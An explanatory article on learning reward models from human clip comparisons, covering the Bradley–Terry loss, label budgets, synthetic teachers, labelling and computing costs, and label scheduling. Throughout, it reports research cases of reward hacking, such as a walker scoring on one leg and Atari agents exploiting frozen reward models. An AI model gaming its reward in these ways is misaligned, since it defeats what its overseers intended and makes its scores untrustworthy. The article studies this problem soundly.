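# Limits on human input and training time in learning reward functions from human feedback

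## How does an agent learn a reward function from human comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a numerical score for what happened. A training algorithm gradually adjusts the agent so that its scores rise. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the scores. When nobody can write that rule, researchers can train a neural network to produce the scores instead. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair, and the network learns to give scores that agree with their picks. This is called preference-based reinforcement learning. The better-known term, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also covers other kinds of feedback. A typical agent trains for millions of steps,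 while people compare a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of clips.

### Steps, rewards and returns

An agent might control a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. At each moment, the agent receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, and responds with an action, such as how hard to turn each joint. The physics simulator then computes the next moment. Each round is called an environment step. The *policy*, the part that training changes, is the network that turns observations into actions.

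In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also supplies a reward, a single number, at every step. The *return* adds these rewards up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it arrives:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In an example from the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The faster route therefore has the higher return. The training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and nothing else in the set-up defines the task.

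Most tasks that people want a robot to do have no ready-made reward like the score in a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings and it is unclear what that formula should be. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but the agent then optimises that instead. The result is usually called reward hacking, behaviour that scores highly without being what the person wanted. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

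One way round this is for a person to demonstrate the task, so that an algorithm can copy the performance or infer a reward from it. But few people can demonstrate how a four-legged body with many joints should run. It is much easier to recognise a good run, which is all that a comparison requires.

A person could also give the reward directly at each step, but this is impractical because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and someone would have to watch all of it.

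### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues had people judge a sliver of the experience, less than 1% of it, and fitted a second network to the judgments. This network, the *reward model*, takes an observation and an action and returns a number. It then supplies the reward for all the steps that no person ever sees. Four things happen over and over:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces a stretch of behaviour.
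2. The software cuts pairs of clips from that behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip of each pair.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, with the reward model's outputs as the rewards.

These run side by side. The agent goes on practising while the person decides, using whatever version of the reward model is current.

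The clips lasted one to two seconds. On the robot tasks they lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 environment steps depending on the robot. Raters were asked to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. For the one-legged hopper, they were to judge movement to the right first and use the height of the robot's centre to break ties. Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the software discarded the "can't tell" answers. Each answer it kept is one *label*, and the *label budget* is the total number of labels a training run may ask for. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

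The person has to keep comparing clips while the agent learns. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, and the reward model has little data to support its outputs there. Christiano and colleagues tried the simpler method of collecting all the labels at the start and fitting the reward model once, and it worked badly. On the video game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

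### From answers to rewards

A person's answer covers a whole clip, while the agent needs a reward for every step. A formula from 1950s statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the two. Add up the reward model's outputs over the steps of clip 1 and call the sum $R_1$. Do the same for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

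The probability depends only on the gap between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Training then compares these probabilities with the answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

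$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, these values are swapped if the person chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all labels, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 1.5 over clip 1 and 0.5 over clip 2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 0.73. If the person does prefer clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap. If the person prefers clip 2, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training lowers the sum for clip 1 and raises the sum for clip 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the unexpected answer produces a gradient nearly three times as large.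 If the person judges the clips equally good, training moves the two sums closer together.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression, a basic statistical tool, applied to reward differences. The method has hardly changed since 2017. *PrefO2O* (2026), for example, still sums rewards over each clip, turns the sums into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model and minimises the cross-entropy.

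A label doesn't directly show which steps in a clip decided the comparison. Clips from the Atari video games had 25 steps, so each label constrains only the difference between two sums of 25 rewards. The network can separate good steps from idle ones only by seeing similar steps in many different clips, which is harder when labels are scarce. The zero point of the reward is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

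Raters also make careless mistakes, and under the plain formula a wrong answer produces a loss of about 10 when the gap in predicted reward is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, so no single label can produce a loss of more than about 3. In the worked example, this changes the prediction only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71.

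This method does not require human preferences to be sums of numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the preference model a local approximation to a more complex process, useful because it gives a simple loss. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained to rank clips correctly, but the policy is then trained to maximise the reward model's outputs. A model that ranks familiar clips well can still lead the policy to behave badly.

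It helps to know where the reward model is unreliable, so Christiano and colleagues train an *ensemble* of reward models, usually three, each on its own random resample of the labels. The reward is the average of their normalised outputs. When the models' predictions differ about which clip a person would prefer, the labels collected so far are not enough to determine the answer, and the software can ask the person to compare those clips first.

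### Fresh experience and stored experience

Once a reward model exists, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on it. The choice of algorithm greatly affects how much practice the agent needs.

*On-policy* algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done. After each update, they discard that experience as out of date and collect more. PPO, a widely used algorithm, works this way, as do the two that Christiano and colleagues used. *Off-policy* algorithms such as SAC (soft actor-critic) keep past experience in a *replay buffer*. Each entry records an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. The algorithm repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer, including steps that much older versions of the policy took. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that off-policy algorithms need fewer interactions with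 the environment because they reuse data. Kaufmann and colleagues add that on-policy training is usually more stable.

The reward model changes whenever new labels arrive, so the rewards stored in old buffer entries come from earlier versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues preferred on-policy methods because these methods cope better with a changing reward. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues switched to SAC and recomputed the stored rewards whenever the reward model changed, which is called relabelling. The off-policy version of the loop is now common. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), for example, alternates between updating a reward model and training a SAC policy on it, with a fixed number of comparisons in each round.

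### Synthetic teachers

Testing such methods on people is slow. More fundamentally, nobody can measure how well the agent did if the true reward exists only in someone's head. In most experiments, researchers therefore use tasks that already have a reward, hide it from the agent, and let a program answer the comparisons. This *synthetic teacher* adds up the true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. It answers instantly, and researchers can later score the agent on the hidden reward.

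A simulated teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true total reward is also far more reliable than any person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that includes simulated teachers with deliberate flaws. One reverses 10% of its answers. Another gives more weight to the end of the clip than to the beginning, as a forgetful viewer might. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare a tie when the totals are close. A noisy teacher chooses according to the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards multiplied by a constant β. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect teacher. If the two clips have true totals of 1.5 and 0.5, the perfect teacher always picks the first clip, the teacher that reverses answers picks it 90% of the time, and the noisy teacher at β = 1 picks it 73% of the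 time.

Scripted answers are still common. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses them and adds noise in the style of *B-Pref*, at levels that change 16% and 28% of the labels. A figure for "feedback" in this literature may therefore refer to a program's answers rather than to human work.

### Human time, environment steps and computation

Running the loop takes human time, environment steps and computation. An environment step takes little computation in a simulator, but on a physical robot it takes real time. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes PPO as needing too much experience to be used on physical robots. Computation can partly replace environment steps, since an off-policy algorithm makes many updates from data it already has.

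*Feedback efficiency* is how well the agent performs for a given number of labels. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues measure it by fixing the number of labels and dividing the agent's return by the return that reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it would have with the true reward. *Sample efficiency* is how well the agent performs for a given number of environment steps. An agent that explores for a long time before anyone answers a question may need fewer labels but more steps. *UBP2* (2026) treats the two as separate problems and notes that collecting experience can be impractical in high-risk environments, even when labels are easy to get.

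Human input and training time are linked during training because the labels have to follow the policy as it changes, so an agent that learns slowly needs supervision for longer. *SPLC* (2026), a paper on robots that move through crowds, describes the need to keep querying people during training as a main drawback of learning this way. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues attribute the 2017 method's poor feedback efficiency to the poor sample efficiency of its on-policy algorithms.

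The number of labels used in a longer training run depends on the schedule for collecting them. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the labels before training began, then let the rate of questions fall to half its starting value after 2 million steps and a third after 4 million. Under that schedule, the number of labels after the initial batch grows with the logarithm of training time. An agent that needs 20 million steps would use about three and a half times as many of these labels as one that needs 2 million. But someone has to be available to answer questions for a run ten times as long, and if the label budget is fixed, the same number of answers has to cover ten times as much behaviour.

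## What do human labels and training time cost?

An agent learning an Atari game in these experiments trains for 50 million steps. Each second of play contains about 15 steps, so watching all of it at normal speed would take a person 926 hours, or 23 working weeks. Scoring every step, at one second each, would take almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. A training run takes only about a day because 16 copies of the game run at once and none is limited to normal speed.

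Comparisons reduce the human work to hours. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used at most 6,800 labels for a run of 50 million steps. Each label compares two 25-step clips, so the labels cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience. They assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, which makes this about nine hours of work.

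A simulated robot learned to do backflips from even less feedback. It needed about 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs make 45 minutes of footage. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. This is one example, and the researchers gave the labels themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly a hired rater could teach the same thing.

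### What 700 and 5,500 labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. Each robot task used 700 human labels and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. The researchers scored the agents trained with these labels on each task's true reward, which was hidden from those agents, and trained other agents directly on that reward for comparison.

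On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Agents trained on 1,400 labels from a synthetic teacher did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it rewards any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent receives reward earlier.

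The Atari results were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for agents to come close to the true-reward agents. With synthetic labels on Seaquest and Qbert, agents eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but did not reach it. With 5,500 human labels, the Qbert agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, while the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

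Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results with synthetic labels and with the true reward are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. A good or bad result with human labels may therefore be partly due to luck.

### The 2017 cost estimate

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari training run. They rented a machine with 16 processors and an Nvidia K80 graphics card for about $700 a month. A run took about a day, so it cost roughly $25 in computing. They counted 5,000 labels as five hours of work, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage.

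They concluded from these two numbers that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. A run costs $61 in total, and halving the labels lowers that to $43. Cutting the labels to a tenth lowers it to about $29. After that, even free labels would save less than $4, so reducing the cost of computing would save more.

Five hours for 5,000 labels means 3.6 seconds each, which is near the fast end of the range that Christiano and colleagues measured. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues used, the same labels would take 6.7 hours and cost $48. The estimate also leaves out the five minutes contractors spent playing each game before labelling it, and the time researchers spent writing the instructions and building the labelling website. None of this changes the estimate much. It depends more on the assumptions that the labellers earn the minimum wage and that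 the run works the first time.

### Prices in 2026

Computing for such a run costs $25 a day, the same as in 2017, although the 2017 price also included the 16 processors. The current figure is for one older graphics card (GPU), which rented for a median of $1.06 an hour in November 2026, down from $1.77 in October 2024, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

Newer cards cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price of the H100, a card widely used to train large AI models, at $3.53 an hour in mid-October. At the transaction price of $2.74 an hour, a day would cost $66, though a run of the 2017 size would probably take less than a day. These prices can also rise, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100 as AI companies' demand for the cards jumped.

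Expert labour costs far more than the minimum wage. Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to train AI models, says that workers on its platform earn more than $95 an hour on average. On 4 December 2026, median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 an hour for attorneys.

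The table repeats the 2017 calculation at some of these rates, with five hours of labelling and $25 of computing.

| Pay per hour | Labelling | Labelling and computing | The same with half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25, the US minimum wage in 2017 | $36 | $61 | $43 |
| $24, the lowest expert rate in AITraining.jobs' comparison | $120 | $145 | $85 |
| $95, the average at Mercor | $475 | $500 | $263 |
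| $400, the attorneys' rate from PYMNTS | $2,000 | $2,025 | $1,025 |

At $95 an hour, labelling costs 19 times as much as computing, so halving the number of labels nearly halves the total cost. If the worker is paid $95 an hour, the client pays more. The research firm Sacra estimates that contractor payments make up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, which would put the client's price at roughly $135 to $160 an hour.

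The 2017 conclusion still looks about right for tasks that anyone can judge in a few seconds, but it fails for tasks that need expertise. The table probably understates by how much, since an expert judgment usually takes longer than a glance at two clips. At $95 an hour, a label that takes 4.8 seconds costs 13 cents. A five-minute label would cost about $8, and 5,500 of them would cost more than $43,000.

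### Failed runs and repeated runs

The other assumption, that one run is enough, did not hold for an outside programmer. Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes an attempt to rebuild the method of Christiano and colleagues from their paper as a side project. Rahtz planned for three months but took eight. He spent about $850 on rented computing, in addition to using free time on a university cluster. That is 34 times the $25 estimate for a successful run and more than 20 times the cost of 5,000 labels at minimum wage.

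Most of the time went into finding mistakes. Getting the program to work on even a simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. One mistake, in how the program rescaled the rewards and the pixels, took up a couple of months, although the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Later, Rahtz corrected an error in how the reward model applied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This completely broke the agent's training, but the reward model's accuracy looked the same as before.

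Training time slows experiments, and using fewer labels doesn't fix that. If a reward model can predict people's answers well and still fail to train an agent, the only real test is to train one. Rahtz needed about 10 hours on 16 processors to train a Pong agent. When each run takes a night, a researcher testing ideas one at a time can try only a handful in a week.

Even a correct program doesn't train successfully every time. Training depends on random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's early actions, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Late in the project, Rahtz ran three more copies of a job that had succeeded on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one of them succeeded. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but they show that a program that works once may not work reliably. Testing an idea on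 Pong with three seeds took 480 processor-hours and cost about $15.

If one run in three works, an experimenter needs three attempts on average. The effect on the 2017 estimate depends on whether the labels can be reused. If every attempt needs its own 5,000 labels, labelling and computing costs both triple, and the total rises from $61 to $183. If all the attempts could share one set, computing would rise to $75 while labelling stayed at $36, which would strengthen the argument that labels are no longer the main expense. The actual cost lies between these two cases, because a judgment about two old clips remains valid but each new agent also needs some labels on its own behaviour.

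Repetition also helps explain why researchers rely so heavily on synthetic teachers. Christiano and colleagues would have needed about 105 hours of human labelling to repeat each of the seven Atari experiments three times, at five hours per run. With a synthetic teacher, they needed only computing time.

### When labels arrive more slowly than training

Labelling takes calendar time as well as working time. Ibarz and colleagues divided a run into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The synthetic teacher provided labels immediately after each round. People provided them about every six hours, or about every 12 rounds, so the agent took some 1.2 million steps between batches of human labels. At that pace a full run lasts about 250 hours, so the nine hours of labelling are spread over more than ten days, and someone has to be available throughout.

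Slower training also raises computing's share of the cost. If one older graphics card were enough for the run, 250 hours at Sarı's 2026 price would cost $265, while nine hours of labelling at the 2017 minimum wage would cost about $66. So even for the same kind of task and with low-paid labellers, computing can cost less than labelling or much more.

Between batches of labels, the policy keeps learning from a reward model that nobody is correcting. Ibarz and colleagues tested the extreme case by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. The new agents had learned behaviour that increased the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When labelling continues, raters see such behaviour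 soon after it becomes common and can mark it down.

Labels can also arrive at the wrong moments. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked at uneven rates, so the labels sometimes clustered in a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The server also sometimes ran out of clips to label, and the contractors' instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page when this happened.

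A lone experimenter can't keep a steady stream of answers going for a day. If the program continues while that person is asleep, the reward model trains on the same few labels over and over and begins to fit their accidents, and the policy follows it. One remedy is to make labelling and training take turns:

1. The agent produces a batch of clips.
2. The program waits until the person has compared them all.
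3. The reward model trains for a fixed number of passes over the labels.
4. The policy trains for a fixed number of rounds and then stops to produce the next batch.

The person can now leave at any point without harm, but the person and the computer each spend time waiting for the other.

In a small teaching implementation that alternates between labelling and training, a cart learned to balance a pole in two rounds. After the first round, the pole stayed up but the cart drifted left; the second nearly removed the drift. Labelling and training together took less than half an hour. In Pong, the agent learned to return balls in the lower half of the screen but lost every point when the ball was in the upper half. The developers thought more training would probably have fixed this, but they did not try it. Alternating keeps the reward model from running short of labels, but the agent still needs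 millions of training steps.

### How little a comparison conveys

Labels are cheap to give because they contain so little. An answer to a question with two options conveys at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and often it conveys less. If the reward model already predicts with probability *p* that the person will choose the first clip, the average information in the answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

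If the reward model gives a probability *p* that a person will prefer the first of two options, the person's label provides an average of one bit of information at *p* = 0.5, 0.84 bits at 0.73, and only 0.29 bits at 0.95. The person spends about the same few seconds in each case.

Labeling mistakes reduce the figure further. Ibarz and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of their human labels were wrong. A label can convey at most 0.71 bits about which clip is really better if the error rate is 5%, and at most 0.53 if it is 10%. At 750 labels an hour, that makes roughly 400 to 540 bits an hour. This agrees with their statement that preferences provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human", which is one reason they added recorded human play as another source of information.

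Letting raters call a tie raises the theoretical limit to 1.58 bits per comparison, but in practice ties are often the least useful answers. In a game where points are rare, most pairs of clips contain no points, so the rater can only say that neither is better.

A full set of 6,800 two-way answers contains at most 6,800 bits, or 850 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of text. The training algorithm has to use this information to set at least 60,000 weights in the Atari reward model. It can do so because many settings of the weights give nearly the same rewards and the designers limit the network in other ways.

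A comparison also doesn't directly show how much better one clip is than the other. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and the label is the same in both cases. Ibarz and colleagues explain that to learn that 100 is much better than 11, the reward model needs other pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards. In their experiments with the submarine game Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface, partly because the labels did not convey how much more it would earn by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies.

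An experiment with a different kind of network shows how demanding this can become. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used comparisons to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next when an agent takes an action. The rater judges which of two predicted outcomes is more realistic. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula from before, but replaces the summed rewards with the log-probability that the world model assigns to each outcome. A synthetic teacher made every comparison by checking which outcome was closer to the truth.

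The world model needed about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, each of which shows the actual next state. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the error was 0.018 with a million labels and 0.020 with the recordings. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need 1,333 hours to give a million. The ratio of a thousand labels to one recording is approximate, and it is too high for some tasks. On a sliding puzzle with 25 squares, the error was 0.01 with a million labels and 0.66 with the recordings, so matching the recordings would have taken far fewer labels.

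The gap is large because a recorded transition gives the correct value of every square on the board, while a label gives one answer about two whole boards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that a reward model's task is also easier, since it outputs a single number and a world model has to predict an entire state. This is a large part of why a few thousand labels can be enough to train an agent to play Pong but would not be enough to train a network to model the game's dynamics.

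Comparisons worked much better for correcting a world model that had already learned from other data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues started with models trained on 500 recorded transitions from small mazes and added 1,600 labels, about two hours of work at the Atari rate. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the share of correct predictions rose from 87.6% to 93.2% when the comparisons started from random positions, and to 97.2% when they started mostly from positions where several copies of the model disagreed.

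## How does a small label budget shape the reward model and its training?

When labels are few, a score out of ten has the advantage that it could convey more than the single bit in a comparison, but a rater has to keep to the same scale across hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues found consistent scores especially hard to get on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip.

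Christiano and colleagues also tested scores without human inconsistency, by having a synthetic teacher report the exact true reward of each clip and training the reward model to predict it. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels, this worked much worse than comparisons, even though each score contained more information, probably because the size of the rewards varies a great deal. Training minimised the squared error, so a few clips with very large rewards could dominate it, whereas a comparison uses only the order of the two clips. On the Atari games, they reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem, and neither method was consistently better. Real scores would be noisier than the synthetic teacher's, so this test probably understates the case for comparisons.

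### How long a clip should be

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that one-step clips would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. In general, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long raters take to judge a clip. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening a clip further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip in that range, so they used clips of one to two seconds.

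In earlier studies, people compared whole runs of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies, but used less than ten times as much human time.

In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Over ten runs, agents trained on longer clips did better than those trained on single steps. Lee and colleagues credit the context a longer clip provides. But a pair of 50-step clips also covers 50 times as much behaviour as a pair of single steps, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. The team used 50-step clips for walking and running tasks and 10-step clips for robot-arm tasks.

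Short clips also have drawbacks. Suppose the true reward is a fixed penalty for every step until the task is done. All clips of equal length in which the task remains unfinished then have the same total reward, so a synthetic teacher that adds up rewards can't rank them. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, warn that fixed-length clips are harmful in this case.

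People also may not judge a clip by adding up what happens in it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites evidence that human judgments of short clips better fit how far each action fell short of the best one available, and therefore compares whole episodes. In its simulated insulin task for a diabetic patient, an episode lasts 5,760 steps. A person could not compare two of those in a few seconds, though a program can do it instantly.

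### Keeping the reward model from memorising its labels

In an Atari run by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model trains on about one label for every 10 steps of play. That makes 5 million over 50 million steps, so the model trains on each of the 5,500 labels about 900 times on average. A network that repeats so few examples so often can overfit, meaning that it memorises the labels, including the mistaken ones, while its rewards for everything else remain close to arbitrary. Most of the details of the reward model's training are meant to prevent this.

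The basic way to check a reward model is to keep some labels out of training and see how well the model predicts them. Christiano and colleagues hold out a fraction 1/*e* of the labels, about 37%, or 258 out of 700, for each of the three members of their ensemble. Each member trains on a random resample of the labels, drawn with replacement, which misses about 37% of them anyway. If the held-out labels are the ones the resample missed, only about 5% of the labels go unused by all three members, because each resample misses different ones.

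Ibarz and colleagues held out the same fraction but trained a single reward model, so about 2,500 of the 6,800 labels served only to measure overfitting. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, those labels took more than three hours of human work.

Both groups use the held-out labels to control L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights. Smaller weights make the network's predictions smoother and individual answers harder to fit. When the loss on held-out labels rises above 1.5 times the training loss, the program strengthens the penalty. When the ratio drops below 1.1, the program weakens it, because the network can then safely fit its labels more closely. The right strength changes during a run, since 500 labels require a tighter constraint than 5,000, and with this rule nobody has to guess it in advance.

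To make memorising harder still, Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the game images, so that the network couldn't recognise a clip by its exact pixels, and penalised large predicted rewards. Dropout makes it harder for the network to rely on any single detail. The assumed 10% rate of random answers also matters more when labels are few, because one careless answer can be a large share of the evidence about a situation.

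Normalising the rewards deals with a different weakness of the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model that already ranks all its training clips correctly can still lower the loss by multiplying all its outputs by a constant greater than 1. Doubling a gap from 1 to 2, for example, reduces the loss on that label from 0.31 to 0.13. The rewards can therefore keep growing while the ranking stays the same. Policy training is very sensitive to the size of the rewards, so Ibarz and colleagues rescaled them every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial and error. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues instead built the network to keep each step's reward between −1 and 1.

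### When to ask for labels

An untrained reward model outputs arbitrary rewards, and a policy trained on them can pick up behaviors that are hard to undo. If a robot learns to lie still, its next clips all look alike, and comparing them adds little information for training the reward model. The first labels therefore affect the rest of training, including which clips people compare.

Christiano and colleagues collected the first 500 Atari labels from a policy that was still acting at random, then trained the reward model for 200 passes over these labels before the policy began to learn. They did this to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy".

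After that the rate of questions declined, as it did on the robot tasks. Ibarz and colleagues followed much the same schedule on Atari, with a labelling rate after *T* steps roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

When 6,300 labels are spread over 50 million steps this way, about 53 go to the first round of 100,000 steps and 5 to the last. The first tenth of training receives around 1,800 labels, and the whole second half around 1,600.

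The second half of training still needs its share of labels because a better agent gets into situations that a beginner rarely reaches. A beginner at Breakout rarely clears a wall of blocks, so early clips contain little about what to do afterwards. New labels can also have less influence as old ones accumulate. After 5,000 labels, another 50 make up only about 1% of the training data. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model no longer trained on any clips from random play.

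*PEBBLE* uses a simpler schedule. With 1,400 labels on the two-legged walker, Lee and colleagues asked for 140 labels every 20,000 steps, which used up the budget after ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps. An agent that learns this quickly reaches most of the relevant situations before the labels run out.

### Why the labels cannot all come first

When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Collecting labels this way would otherwise be far more convenient, because raters would be needed for only one short session.

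The endless rallies in Pong show how this happens. An untrained player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model trained on these clips can learn that losing a point is bad, but it has little chance to learn that winning one is good. The best policy under that reward keeps the ball in play forever. A rater could have corrected the reward model by comparing a few of these rallies with a winning shot, but the label budget was used up by the time the rallies appeared.

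More labels of the same kind would not have helped much. These runs already had about 5,000 labels, close to the full Atari budget, and all those labels covered beginner-level play.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Suppose instead that the labels arrive throughout training and the agent learns to play well. The finished reward model has then been trained on clips ranging from random play to skilled play. A natural next step would be to save it and use it to train other agents with no further human work. An Atari run takes about nine hours of labelling, so training ten agents on one reward model would save about 81 hours.

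Ibarz and colleagues tested this idea by training new agents on their frozen reward models. The new agents seemed to have an advantage, because they learned from the start with a reward model that the original agents had only at the end. But they didn't do significantly better than agents trained in the usual way in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they exploited the reward model.

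Timing is part of the explanation. The reward models trained on synthetic labels usually tracked the true score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. If a model gives some of the reward for a point to the moments just before it, an agent can collect that reward by repeating those moments without ever scoring. Points are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so a large share of the labels were uninformative ties.

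Agents whose reward model kept receiving labels sometimes found such loopholes too. Their scores dropped for a while, especially when the labels contained mistakes, and then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only when the labelling had stopped.

The original agent and its reward model were trained together. When the agent moved towards a loophole in the reward model, the next labels could correct it, but the loopholes it never approached remained. A new agent starts from different random weights and explores in a different order, so it may find one of them.

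McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes this more likely. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and gave each reward model 2,000 synthetic labels in 50 equal batches. They varied how long the original agent practised between batches, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, froze them and trained five new agents on each.

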